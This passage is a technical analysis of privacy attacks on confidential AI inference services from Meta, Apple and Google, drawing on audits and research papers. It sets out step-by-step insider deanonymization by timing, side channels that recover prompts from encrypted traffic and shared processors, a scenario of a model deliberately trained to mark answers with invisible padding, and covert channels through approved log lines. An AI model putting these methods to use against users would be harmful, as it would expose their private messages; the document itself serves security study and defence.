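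An insider who knows where the victim lives can ignore traffic from other regions. Meta's network has roughly 100 edge locations, which are sites near users that pass traffic on to Meta's data centres. Hess and colleagues found that a phone's visits to the credential service and its anonymous requests generally pass through the same edge location, because Fastly's sites follow a similar geographical pattern (TOB-WAPI-4).

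In the auditors' scenario, an engineer proceeds as follows:

1. The engineer changes the routing so that all Private Processing requests from the victim's region go to one data centre during a chosen period.
2. In the edge location's logs, the engineer finds the victim's visit to the credential service and looks for anonymous requests that followed after the usual interval.
3. The engineer finds the same requests in the service's own logs, which can show the token each one carried.
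4. The engineer reduces the number of machines running in that data centre, so that a compromised machine is more likely to receive the victim's request.
5. To check the guess, the engineer sends the victim a message through an outside service such as Twilio and watches for a new request with the suspected token.

The last step works only if the message prompts the victim to use an AI feature while the token is still valid. WhatsApp doesn't summarise messages until the user asks, so the engineer might have to try several times.

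A related finding (TOB-WAPI-6) concerns data that Meta collects about its users for other purposes, including device type, the phone number's country code, connection speed and the number of messages sent and received. This data helps an insider identify who sent a request only if it corresponds to something visible in the anonymous traffic. For example, a person with hundreds of unread messages may send an unusually large request, and a phone with a slow connection may take longer to complete the handshake. Hess and colleagues did not fully review WhatsApp's data collection, but they raised the issue because Meta had not acknowledged the risk in its documentation.

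The auditors rated both findings informational and listed them as unresolved. The attack in TOB-WAPI-4 nevertheless qualifies Bakos Lang and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can target individual users unless Meta colludes with a company such as Fastly. They considered timing a danger if Fastly and Meta compared their records, but in the attack that Hess and colleagues describe, Meta already has both sets of records.

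Meta replied that it intended to change how phones fetch and use tokens, to weaken the correlation between the first fetch and first use. It also expected timing attacks to be difficult once the service had fully rolled out and traffic was steady. On the second finding, Meta said it had seen no evidence that the specific logs it collects could be used to single out users, and promised to keep reassessing the risk. Trail of Bits later said Meta had deliberately not addressed the unresolved findings.

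The sections on routing and threats in Meta's October 2026 white paper do not describe any change to token timing. They say that the app limits its own logging so that it reveals nothing identifying before the gateway selects a machine. An insider may not need to match times for the features that then bypass the relay.

### How many people could have sent the request?

The size of the anonymity set depends on how many similar requests arrive in the period when the victim's request could have arrived:

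anonymity set ≈ requests per second × length of the time window in seconds

The window depends on how much the delay between collecting a token and using it varies, not on how long the delay is. If phones always use a new token 60 to 62 seconds after collecting it, the window is two seconds long. A constant delay therefore gives no protection. Hess and colleagues described the delay in Meta's system as reasonably consistent.

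Meta has about 100 edge locations, and its phones fetched a new token about every two days. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. If each region has 5 million users, an average of 29 phones per second in each region use a new token for the first time. Suppose this rate rises to 40 per second at a busy hour and falls to 0.5 at a quiet one.

| Time window | All 100 regions, average | One region, busy hour | One region, quiet hour |
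|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5,800 | 80 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 29,000 | 400 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 10.4 million | 144,000 | 1,800 |

These are average numbers of unrelated requests. If phones act independently, the chance that no unrelated request arrives in the window is e^(−rate × window). At the quiet hour, this is about 37% for a two-second window and 0.7% for a ten-second one. At the busy hour, it is practically zero. If the insider also knows something about the victim's connection that only one request in ten fits, the 400 candidates become 40.

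#### Repeated observations

An insider who can tell that several anonymous requests came from the same person can make a list of the users who collected a token before each one, and keep only the names that appear on every list. If U is the number of users in the region, C is the number on each list and k is the number of lists, the number of unrelated users who remain is about:

U × (C / U)ᵏ

With 5 million users and the busy-hour figures above, the lists shrink as follows.

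| Observations | 10-second window | 1-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 144,000 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 4,100 |
| 3 | Almost 0 | 120 |
| 4 | Almost 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 0.1 |

Real lists would shrink more slowly, because many of the same users would be active at the same time each day. But even a one-hour window offers limited protection against an insider who can keep watching.

Linking requests from the same sender is difficult. In Google's system, an insider would have to rely on unusual habits, such as regular large uploads. In Meta's, a token can link requests because the phone uses it for several of them. A WhatsApp phone also fetches its next token a fixed number of requests before the current one reaches its limit. If it fetches the token as soon as it reaches that point, it sends a request with the old token at about the time it contacts the credential service, where it is identified.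 An insider could then make two observations from a single token, one when the phone collected it and one when it collected the next.

Test messages can also narrow the list. Suppose there are 400 equally likely tokens, the victim asks for a summary after half of the test messages, and any other token has a 2% chance of appearing in the same short period. Each time the suspected token appears, the odds that it belongs to the victim are multiplied by 25. The probability rises from 0.25% to about 6% after one appearance, 61% after two and 98% after three.

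Google and Meta are therefore right that heavy traffic protects an ordinary user who sends one request at a busy time. The protection is weaker in a quiet region at night, when someone uses the service in an unusual way, or when an insider follows the same person for weeks. Neither company gave readers of the audits any request rates, so outsiders can't calculate how large the anonymity sets are.

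### What the remedies cost

#### Fetching credentials early

WhatsApp already fetches tokens in advance so that a phone does not collect a token just before using it. But the interval between the two has to vary by hours, and using the service must not trigger the fetch. Each phone could, for example, collect a token at a random time every day, whether or not its owner had used the AI features.

This would not slow down requests, because a token would always be ready, but it would require more capacity. In the example, fetching daily instead of every two days would double the load on the credential service from 29 to 58 tokens per second in each region, and many tokens would expire unused. Tokens would also have to stay valid long enough to cover the wait, so cutting off an abusive user would take longer.

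Google could not protect all of its handshake this way. The phone could collect the first token early, but the second depends on a random number that the inference server creates only when the session begins. Google would have to change the protocol to separate the last visit to the issuance server from the request.

#### Random expiry

Hess and colleagues recommended randomising how long a token lasts, how many requests it serves and when the phone fetches its replacement. This would stop an insider from predicting one event from the other. If lifetimes were spread evenly between half the current length and the full length, they would average three-quarters of the current length, and phones would need about a third more tokens.

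If the gateway can see that a token expires at 14:37:12, it can distinguish that token from most others. The auditors therefore advised Meta to round any expiry time in a token to the hour or to midnight. The two recommendations are compatible if the phone replaces tokens at random times but uses rounded expiry times that many other phones share.

#### Delays and batching

Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested random delays and batching, in which a server holds requests and releases them as a group. Both require longer waits when traffic is light, which is also when they are most needed. In the example, collecting 50 first uses of a token takes 1.25 seconds at the busy hour but 100 seconds at the quiet hour, which is too long for someone waiting for a summary. A random delay of up to 10 seconds would slow the average request by 5 seconds but add only about 5 candidates at the quiet hour. Batches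 also arrive in bursts, so the operator needs spare machines or has to make some requests wait again.

The phone or the relay would have to add the delay. If Meta's gateway did it, an insider could still see when each request arrived.

Batching does not disguise one very large request, so size needs a separate remedy. Padding adds meaningless data so that requests of different lengths look the same. If phones padded each request to the next power of two, a request could almost double in size, and the main drawback would be extra bandwidth use. Very large requests would still stand out if few people sent them.

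#### Larger regions

Combining regions increases the number of candidates without making anyone wait for a batch. The benefit is greatest across time zones. If Meta combined a quiet region with 0.5 first uses per second and a busy one with 40, a ten-second window would contain 405 candidates, compared with 5 in the quiet region alone.

Using a wider region makes requests travel farther. Light in optical fibre takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres, so a detour of that length adds about 30 milliseconds to each round trip, and a secure connection needs several round trips. Meta would also have less freedom to send traffic to the nearest site with spare capacity. The logs, too, have to record only the wider region, because an insider can separate the original regions again if the logs still show which edge location first received a request.

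#### Separated privileges and coarser records

As a short-term measure, Hess and colleagues recommended dividing the necessary powers among Meta's staff. Employees who can change the app's Private Processing code and read the service's logs should not also be able to change the routing from edge locations or read detailed logs there. This separation does not slow requests or require more machines, but engineers may need longer to diagnose a fault that affects both parts.

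The division would stop a single engineer from carrying out the whole attack, but not two engineers who cooperated, an outsider who stole both sets of credentials, or Meta itself. A phone also cannot verify that Meta enforces the division.

For the longer term, the auditors advised Meta to collect and keep less data on users' timing, location and connection speed, and to record only coarse figures where possible. If the credential service recorded only the hour of each visit, an insider who searched the logs later would start with 144,000 candidates at the busy hour instead of 400. An insider watching the traffic live would still see the exact times. Engineers would also lose detail that helps them find the causes of slow connections.

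## What can encrypted traffic and shared hardware reveal about the content?

Someone who knows who sent a request may be able to guess its subject from the size and timing of the encrypted answer, even if they don't work for the operator. When a WhatsApp user contacts Private Processing through the relay, their internet provider and Fastly can both see their IP address and the size of every packet. Inside the data centre, the host can also observe how the guest uses the processor they share.

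### Why length survives encryption

Modern encryption scrambles a message but keeps its length, apart from a small constant C:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready. Suppose the answer is "Take it with food" and C is 50 bytes. If the service sends the answer whole, the message is 67 bytes, the same length as many other answers would produce. If the service streams it as four tokens, the messages are 54, 53, 55 and 55 bytes, a sequence that far fewer answers would match. For a streamed answer of 200 tokens, an observer can measure 200 message sizes and the 199 pauses between them.

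*Whisper Leak*, by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), reviews earlier attacks of this kind. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky tried to recover the text of chat assistants' answers. They worked out the length of each token from the packet sizes, then had a language model trained for the task write plausible sentences with matching token lengths. Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each token that its AI products streamed.

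Timing can leak information even if every packet has the same size. Some services speed up a model by having a faster method guess several tokens ahead, so predictable text arrives sooner. The total time can also reveal how many tokens the answer had, which may indicate the language of a translation.

### Recognising a topic from packets

McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify a conversation's topic rather than its words. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and inserted random extra spaces so that the services could not reuse stored answers. For each answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted records and the time between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations, and tested them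 on versions of the question left out of training.

The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models in the paper's results table, although the paper's text gives the number as 17.

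| Model | Tokens per message | Sizes alone | Timing alone | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

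Sending several tokens together does not reliably prevent the attack, as the result for Qwen shows. For Gemini, timing alone revealed almost as much as timing and size combined.

A score of this kind shows little about how well mass surveillance would work, because very few real conversations are about any one sensitive topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore considered a case in which only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

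This projection is fragile. The paper's other figures imply that each test included about 2,340 unrelated questions, so "no false alarms" means none in that number. One false alarm would correspond to about 4.3 in every 10,000 conversations. At 20% recall, the precision would then be:

0.2 / (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4%

More than nine out of ten flagged users would then have been discussing something else. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections cautiously. They add that an attacker could do better with more training data or by watching the same person over several conversations. In a larger experiment with 121,111 recorded conversations, the classifiers kept improving as the data grew.

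### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, as Cloudflare had done.

The researchers measured the attack's accuracy after a real fix only for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They tested two other defences by altering recorded traffic from OpenAI's version of the model.

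| Defence | How they tested it | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each token | Live traffic | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | Simulation | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets at random intervals | Simulation | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These defences were less effective than usual for GPT-4o mini. For most of the models in the simulation, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk. Adding fake packets doesn't slow streaming, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic.

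McDonald and Bar Or judged that Azure's padding probably makes current versions of the attack impractical, even though it lowered the attack's score by less than five percentage points. Their judgment is plausible because a small rise in false alarms ruins a search for a rare topic. It is less reassuring for someone an observer already suspects, because the observer no longer expects the topic to be rare in that person's conversations.

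A TEE does not prevent any of this, because the observer watches the traffic after it has left the protected machine. Meta's version of OHTTP carries messages in chunks, so a streamed answer could produce the same kind of pattern. A feature that waits for the whole summary and sends it in one piece would reveal little more than the summary's length.

### A model that marks its answers

Even the length of a single answer can carry a signal if someone has trained the model to produce one. Hess and colleagues describe a scenario (TOB-WAPI-16) in which a group of Meta engineers deploys a model that gives much longer answers to requests containing certain keywords. The model pads these answers with zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, so the user sees an ordinary summary. The engineers watch the encrypted traffic leaving the model's machine, pick out the unusually long answers,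 and use another flaw to target the people who received them.

As with the malicious pickle files, the model's digest would be in the transparency log, but outside researchers could not inspect the model. Users' transparency reports include the text of each answer, so they might expose the trick if somebody looked for invisible characters.

The auditors rated the finding low in severity and high in difficulty. Meta left it open, replying that an attacker would need a sophisticated method to learn very little about people they could not identify. That is a fair description of the flaw by itself, but an insider who could also match the timing of requests to users could use marked answers to tell which requests were worth tracing.

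Meta takes a stricter approach to some of its internal traffic. In its October 2026 white paper, it sets a goal called non-observability for models that classify their inputs, such as a model that checks whether a request is harmful. Meta aims to hide information such as the size of the traffic between the orchestrator and these models, so that nobody can infer the classification. Otherwise, an observer could use size to tell an encrypted reply of "safe" from a longer one naming a type of harm.

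The white paper does not explain how Meta hides these sizes, and it mentions no padding for the answers sent to users. If the service responds to a harmful request with a short standard refusal, its length may reveal the same classification that Meta hid earlier.

### How much padding costs

Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta pad its answers with a method such as Padmé, which rounds each length up to one of a limited set of sizes. For a message of L bytes, with ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down to a whole number:

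E = ⌊log₂ L⌋

S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1

padded length = L rounded up to a multiple of 2^(E − S)

For 1,000 bytes, E is 9 because 1,000 lies between 2⁹ and 2¹⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 9 is about 3.2, so S is 4. Since E − S is 5, the scheme rounds the length up to a multiple of 2⁵, or 32, which gives 1,024 bytes, an increase of 2.4%. For any message between 256 and 65,535 bytes, the padding adds less than 6.25%.

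The following table compares Padmé with other methods for a service whose answers are between 513 and 4,096 bytes long.

| Method | 1,000 bytes become | 1,100 bytes become | Different sizes an observer can see | Most that it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,584 | Nothing |
| Padmé | 1,024 | 1,152 | 48 | Under 6.25% |
| Next power of two | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3 | Almost 100% |
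| One fixed size | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | About 700% |
| Random, 0 to 255 bytes | 1,000 to 1,255 | 1,100 to 1,355 | Overlapping ranges | 255 bytes |

Padmé hides small natural differences between answers while adding little data, but it would not stop the attack in TOB-WAPI-16. A 4,000-byte answer still looks different from a 1,000-byte one, and a malicious model could choose among 48 sizes to mark different kinds of request. Padding every answer to one fixed size removes this signal if the service also enforces a maximum length, which Hess and colleagues recommended for the longer term. Text answers are so short that even a sevenfold increase in size may be acceptable, but it would not be for images or audio.

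Random padding is weaker when an observer can average it out. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each of 200 streamed tokens. The total padding averages 3,100 bytes and is usually within about 130 bytes of that. An observer can subtract 3,100 to roughly estimate the answer's length, and can still count the tokens and time the pauses.

Batching tokens hides their individual lengths without adding data, but the text appears in bursts. At 50 tokens a second, a group of five arrives every tenth of a second, which few people would notice. Waiting for a complete answer of 200 tokens would take four seconds. The strongest protection is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, even when the model has produced nothing new. This uses more bandwidth and can slow the answer, which is why McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets.

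### What a host can observe inside its own processor

Padding does not protect against an attacker who controls the host. The guest's memory is encrypted, but the host assigns that memory and shares the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, with the guest. The host can therefore learn which parts of memory the guest uses. Software often uses different parts for different data, so this pattern can reveal something about the data.

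Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), from Google and the German research centre CISPA, built *SNPeek*, a free toolkit for measuring these leaks on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. It can record four kinds of signal.

| Signal | Finest detail | How the host obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory pages | 4,096 bytes | It blocks a page and waits for the guest to stop there |
| Cache | 64 bytes | It fills part of the cache, then times its own reads to see what the guest displaced |
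| Encrypted memory | 16 bytes | It checks which encrypted blocks have changed |
| Performance counters | Numbers of instructions and branches | It reads the processor's own statistics |

Moghimi's slides for the conference talk on *SNPeek* include a simple example. A guest counts visits to websites, and the host wants to know whether the victim visited an embarrassing one. The host sends many fake visits to an ordinary site, followed by the victim's encrypted entry. If the victim visited the same site, the guest updates an existing counter; otherwise it creates a new one elsewhere in memory, and the recorded accesses look different.

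Zhang and colleagues measure success by how much the side channel improves the attacker's guess, so accuracy the attacker could have reached without it doesn't count. If two websites were equally likely beforehand, an attacker who is right 90% of the time after watching the guest has gained 40 percentage points.

The team found leaks in all three kinds of privacy software it tested: private database lookups, a system for finding common entries in many people's data, and a system that runs customers' own queries on protected data. One lookup method used oblivious RAM (ORAM), which disguises which record a program is accessing. It could still leak on AMD's hardware, through the same kind of repeats in encrypted memory that *TEE.fail* exploited.

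In the system for customers' queries, a malicious query could send data to the host by using memory in a prearranged pattern. This hidden channel carried at least 497 kilobits per second, enough to transmit a chat of 10,000 plain characters in about 0.16 seconds. Meta does not let users run their own code in its guests, but an attacker who had taken over a program there might use such a channel to pass messages to an accomplice on the host, bypassing the filtered logs.

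### Reading a prompt from the tokenizer

Before a model can process a message, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up a number for each. Hess and colleagues warned that this step could expose messages in Meta's service (TOB-WAPI-26). The guests used an open-source tokenizer, tiktoken, whose memory accesses depended on the text. Tiktoken stored its vocabulary in a hash table, which uses a formula to decide where each entry belongs. The formula included no secret key, which made it easier for an attacker to match memory accesses to tokens.

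The host could observe these accesses in great detail with *SEV-Step* (2023), which can reliably single-step an SEV-SNP guest, running it one instruction at a time. The auditors noted that single-stepping might slow the guest noticeably. They did not attempt the attack, rated the finding informational and recommended further research. Meta left the finding open and said it would follow research in the area.

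That research has since produced a working attack on a similar system. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, recovered users' prompts from a CVM on Intel's TDX. Their victim was llama.cpp, a common program for running language models. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker studies a copy of the program to learn how it arranges the vocabulary in memory.
2. The attacker sends prompts that repeat chosen tokens and watches which pages the guest uses. For Llama 3.2, this locates 128,256 tokens on 2,175 pages and takes about six hours.
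3. When the victim sends a prompt, the host records which 64-byte blocks the tokenizer reads.
4. The attacker converts these blocks back into tokens. A second language model can then separate the prompt from fragments that the tokenizer tried along the way.

The team tested the attack on 500 questions, and the victim machine processed each one only once. The team assumed that the attacker had already completed the six-hour search.

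| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original text | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Average time to tokenize during the attack | 62 milliseconds | 346 milliseconds |

In another test, with 500 invented personal profiles, the attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. A user would hardly notice the delay the attack causes. Moving the model to a GPU would not prevent the attack, because the tokenizer normally still runs on the main processor. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but does not need the model itself.

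These results do not show that the attack works against Meta. The test machine had one processor core and handled one prompt at a time, whereas a busy server may process many at once and mix their traces. Meta also uses different software and AMD processors. The difference in processors offers little reassurance, because Intel's TDX has defences against single-stepping and direct page tracking, and Hornetz and colleagues still found another way to trace the guest. *TDXploit* even single-stepped a TDX guest, at one instruction every 3.7 milliseconds. *CounterSEVeillance* found 228 types of performance data that a hostile host could read from AMD's SEV-SNP guests. I would no longer treat TOB-WAPI-26 as theoretical.

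An attacker who can run software on the same processor as the model may not need to control the host. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a program that recovered the full text of a model's answers by watching the cache it shared with the model. The attack was tested on popular frameworks for running models locally. As with Januscape, the risk is greater on a public cloud than on Meta's dedicated hosts.

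#### Possible repairs

Hess and colleagues proposed two long-term repairs. The first is to give the hash table a new random key for each message, so that a map of the vocabulary becomes useless almost immediately. But the guest would have to rearrange a table of perhaps 100,000 entries for every message. The second is to tokenize the text on the phone and send only the token numbers. The phone would then need the right vocabulary for each model. It would also have to turn the answer back into text, because Hornetz and colleagues believe their method could be adapted to read answers.

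Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and considered its performance acceptable. Restarting the program more often would also help a little, because the attacker would have to repeat the six-hour search after each restart. Apple's attestation of the host's software in Google's data centres makes it harder for an insider to install a hypervisor that traces the guest. Non-targetability limits the damage, since a host can trace only the requests that reach it.

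### Shared prompt caches

A model server can also leak one user's text to another through its key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results from processing a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the server can reuse those results and answer sooner. *Spill The Beans* (2025) summarises research in which attackers used this difference in speed to reconstruct private prompts.

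Suppose one user has asked, "Should I tell my employer about my diabetes?" An attacker sends several prompts with the same opening words, each naming a different illness. The prompt that gets the fastest response probably matches the stored one. The attacker can then guess the next words in the same way. The attacker needs an account on a service that shares its cache between users, but no access to the host.

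Meta's model server prevents this by discarding its cache with each request. The phone sends the whole conversation with each new message, and the model has to process it all again, which takes extra computation. A separate cache for each user would save some of that work, but the server would then have to recognise returning users, which the anonymous credentials are meant to prevent.

### Why chip makers leave side channels to software

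AMD, Intel and Arm all exclude leaks through page tables and caches from the threats their CVMs are meant to prevent, according to Zhang and colleagues. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to the attack on Intel's processors, classes the techniques as known behaviour outside the company's threat model and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise says that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidelines.

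The chip makers have practical reasons for this position. A host has to assign memory and processor time to its guests, and a shared cache uses expensive hardware efficiently, because a portion reserved for one guest would go unused while that guest was idle. The developer can also identify which of a program's data is secret, while the processor can't.

Their advice works well for encryption, where a short calculation can follow the same steps whatever the key is. It is much harder to apply to a language service, because a tokenizer that hid its lookups in the simplest way would have to read its entire vocabulary for every token. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general defences are usually too slow, and recommend measuring each program and protecting the parts that leak.

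The chip makers have closed some channels. Intel stops the host from reading a guest's encrypted memory, and AMD has designed similar protection for its Zen 5 processors, along with a way to hide performance counters. As of December 2025, KVM, the Linux hypervisor, supported neither of AMD's features. Both companies' processors still have page and cache leaks.

Operators such as Meta must therefore do the remaining work, and their users cannot tell from an attestation whether the software hides its memory accesses. Researchers with access to Meta's guest images can check this with *SNPeek*, which runs on ordinary AMD servers. Testing Meta's current tokenizer under realistic traffic would answer much of the question that the auditors left open.

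## What leaves the machine through logs, crash reports and telemetry?

The designers of a confidential machine deliberately let logs and telemetry leave it, unlike the data that leaks through side channels. Engineers can't log in to a production CVM to see why it is slow, so they depend on what it exports, including log lines about single events, metrics such as requests per minute, and crash reports. If any of these contains a user's words, the operator receives them without any attack.

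When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), it described how ordinary cloud services can leak user data. A new version of a service may accidentally log sensitive data that the old one didn't, and researchers would have no way to notice. A load balancer that decrypts traffic may record thousands of whole requests while someone is troubleshooting. An administrator who copies data from a live server during an outage may copy users' data too.

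Error messages are a common source of leaks because they often quote the input that caused the error. If a Python program tries to convert the words "biopsy on Tuesday" to a number, the error message contains those words. Developers normally log every error, so part of a private message ends up in the log.

Operators need some logs and telemetry, because without them engineers would learn of faults only from complaints and could miss signs of an attack. Apple left remote shells and general-purpose logging out of PCC. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a server, and only after several independent layers of review. In 2026 a researcher published a way around these controls.

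### The flaw in Apple's start-up program

Drinor Selmanaj found the flaw, CVE-2026-20685, in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies him as the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry. Selmanaj's own account is Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Together with the description in Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, it gives the following sequence:

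1. When a PCC server starts, a program called darwin-init runs first, with root privileges. It fetches the server's configuration, then downloads, unpacks and installs signed packages of software.
2. The program reads the first four bytes of each package to choose an unpacking routine. Any package that is not in one of Apple's own two formats goes to a general routine.
3. That routine joined each file name in the package to the name of the destination folder without checking it. A file name can contain symbols that mean "go up one folder", so a file could end up outside the destination. This is called path traversal.
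4. Selmanaj built a package that contained a valid software bundle and an extra settings file for one of PCC's logging services. The bundle had to be valid because the server would not have finished starting if the installation had failed.
5. The program then restarted the server's ordinary software. The logging service started because it found the settings file, and sent the server's telemetry to a computer that Selmanaj controlled.

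Two other checks could have stopped the attack. In the source code Apple published, the function that should have validated the package's configuration was empty. The configuration could include a hash of each package, but this was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave out the hashes.

Apple says the attacker needs "a privileged network position". Apple doesn't define this in its short advisory, but it presumably means the ability to intercept or answer a server's traffic while the server starts, which an insider on the data-centre network might have. Someone who can only send requests to Apple Intelligence would not have that position.

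The tests showed what happens once a malicious configuration and package arrive, but they did not involve Apple's production servers or show how hard delivery would be in a real data centre. Apple assigned a CVE number and paid a $150,000 bounty, which suggests that it took this attack route seriously.

#### The advisory and its score

Apple's advisory appears in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw. Apple published it on 18 May 2026 and said that better validation in PCC Release 5E290.3 had fixed the problem. Selmanaj's account followed on 31 July.

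The US agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 in the record and noted no known exploitation at the time. Cyber Security News misattributes the score to Apple.

The score seems low for what Selmanaj demonstrated. CISA rated the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none, which matches Apple's description of an information leak. But an attacker who can write files as root can also compromise the machine's integrity. Changing only the integrity rating to high raises the score to 8.1 under the standard formula, which moves the flaw from "medium" to "high".

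### What leaked and what did not

The redirected telemetry included general server events and data about individual requests. The table shows the fields that Cyber Security News lists and what an attacker might learn from them.

| Field | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of input tokens | The length of the prompt |
| Figures on output tokens | The length of the answer |
| Application identifier | Which app sent the request |
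| Workload type | What kind of task the user wanted |
| Request identifier | Which log entries belong to the same request |
| Device-grouping data | Which group of devices the request came from |
| Delays and figures on speculative decoding | How quickly the model answered, and perhaps how predictable the text was |

Apple's source code reportedly marks some of this data as information that should not appear in public logs. The attack therefore redirected telemetry that contained more than an outsider should have seen.

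ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says that the text of prompts and answers did not leak. This is an automated summary and therefore weak evidence, but it is supported by the fact that none of the listed fields holds message text. An attacker with the same flaw might still have been able to reach the text. Selmanaj demonstrated one use of the ability to write files as root, and another approved service might have responded to a different file in a more harmful way.

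The leaked data could still help identify the sender of a request. Suppose an attacker has used timing to narrow the victim's request down to 400 candidates, and that prompts are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 2,000 tokens. If the attacker knows the exact length of the victim's prompt, on average 0.2 of the other 399 requests will match. If the attacker can only estimate the length to within 10 tokens, perhaps from the size of the encrypted traffic leaving the victim's phone, about four others will match. The application identifier might then rule out most of those.

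### Could attestation have shown the change?

Cyber Security News reports that the attestation appeared to cover the approved software and packages but not the files on the server's writable data volume. An altered server would have produced the same measurement as a clean one, so a phone connecting to it would not have detected the change. These files are another unmeasured input at start-up, like the settings file in Meta's guest.

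The attack did not break Apple's promise that the attestation would include all code on the server, because the new file was data and the service that read it was Apple's own approved program.

Another of Apple's protections limited how long the change could last. The server encrypts its data volume with a random key. Whenever its security processor, the Secure Enclave, restarts, the server replaces the key and the old contents become unreadable. The restart during the attack affected only ordinary software, so the file survived. A full restart should have erased the file, but an attacker still on the network could have delivered it again during the next start-up.

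Apple could have made the change visible by measuring the settings on the data volume after installation and before the server accepted requests. Phones would then have needed a list of approved values, which is hard to maintain if settings differ between servers. It would be simpler to put the telemetry's destination in the measured software, so that no file on the data volume could change it. Apple would have to publish a new release whenever it moved its log collector, but that should happen rarely.

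Now that a fix exists, a phone can use attestation to refuse releases earlier than 5E290.3, but attestation still can't show whether someone tampered with a server running one of those earlier releases.

The case also supports Apple's policy of publishing its software. Selmanaj worked from an image and source code that Apple had released, so he could see the empty validation function. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the same mistake in an ordinary cloud service.

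### Meta's log filter

Meta filters the logs that leave its guests, dropping every line that isn't on an allowlist. The allowlist is part of the measured guest image, so an insider can't add a line without changing the launch digest, and researchers with access to the image can read the list. Meta also limits which metrics a guest exports and how often it can send diagnostic data.

Putting the list in the image avoids the weakness in Apple's design. The limits on metrics and diagnostic data need the same protection, so software inside the measured guest should enforce them too.

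How much an allowlist protects depends on what each approved line may contain. Compare these three entries:

| Approved entry | What can leave |
|---|---|
| `model failed to load` | Only the fact that it happened |
| `request failed, code [number from 1 to 50]` | One of 50 values |
| `request failed: [error text]` | Anything the error message quotes, including a user's words |

The third entry would make the list almost useless, but a hurried reviewer might approve it because it looks like the second. Fixed text and narrow numerical ranges are safer, but engineers must then predict what they will need to know during a fault. If they leave something out, they have to build, log and deploy a new image before they can see it.

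#### Leaks through approved lines

An attacker who has taken over a program in the guest can use harmless lines as a code. Suppose the list contains 64 fixed lines. Choosing one of them conveys 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64. A program that writes 100 lines a second can then send 600 bits a second, and a chat of 10,000 plain characters, at 8 bits each, takes a little over two minutes:

80,000 bits ÷ 600 bits per second ≈ 133 seconds

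With a limit of 10 lines a minute, the same program can send only 1 bit a second, so sending the chat takes about 22 hours. But a 16-digit card number needs only about 53 bits and would leak in less than a minute. A rate limit protects long texts much better than short secrets. It also delays engineers most during a serious fault, when a machine produces many errors at once.

These calculations assume the filter is still working, but an attacker with root in the guest can bypass it, as described in the section on kernel bugs.

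#### Metrics from a quiet machine

Unlike logs, metrics combine requests, but they still reveal individual ones when there are few to combine. Suppose a guest reports every ten seconds how many tokens it has processed in total, and the total rises from 81,200 to 83,042 between two reports. If the guest handled only one request in that time, the request contained 1,842 tokens, which is the same kind of information that leaked from Apple's server.

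A service can withhold a figure until it covers a minimum number of requests, report less often or round the numbers. All three make it harder for engineers to notice a short fault on a single machine. Meta restricts which metrics leave the guest, but this helps only if the metrics it allows out do not describe individual requests.

There is little public evidence on how well Meta's log filter works, because Trail of Bits left it out of its review.

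### Logs on the user's phone

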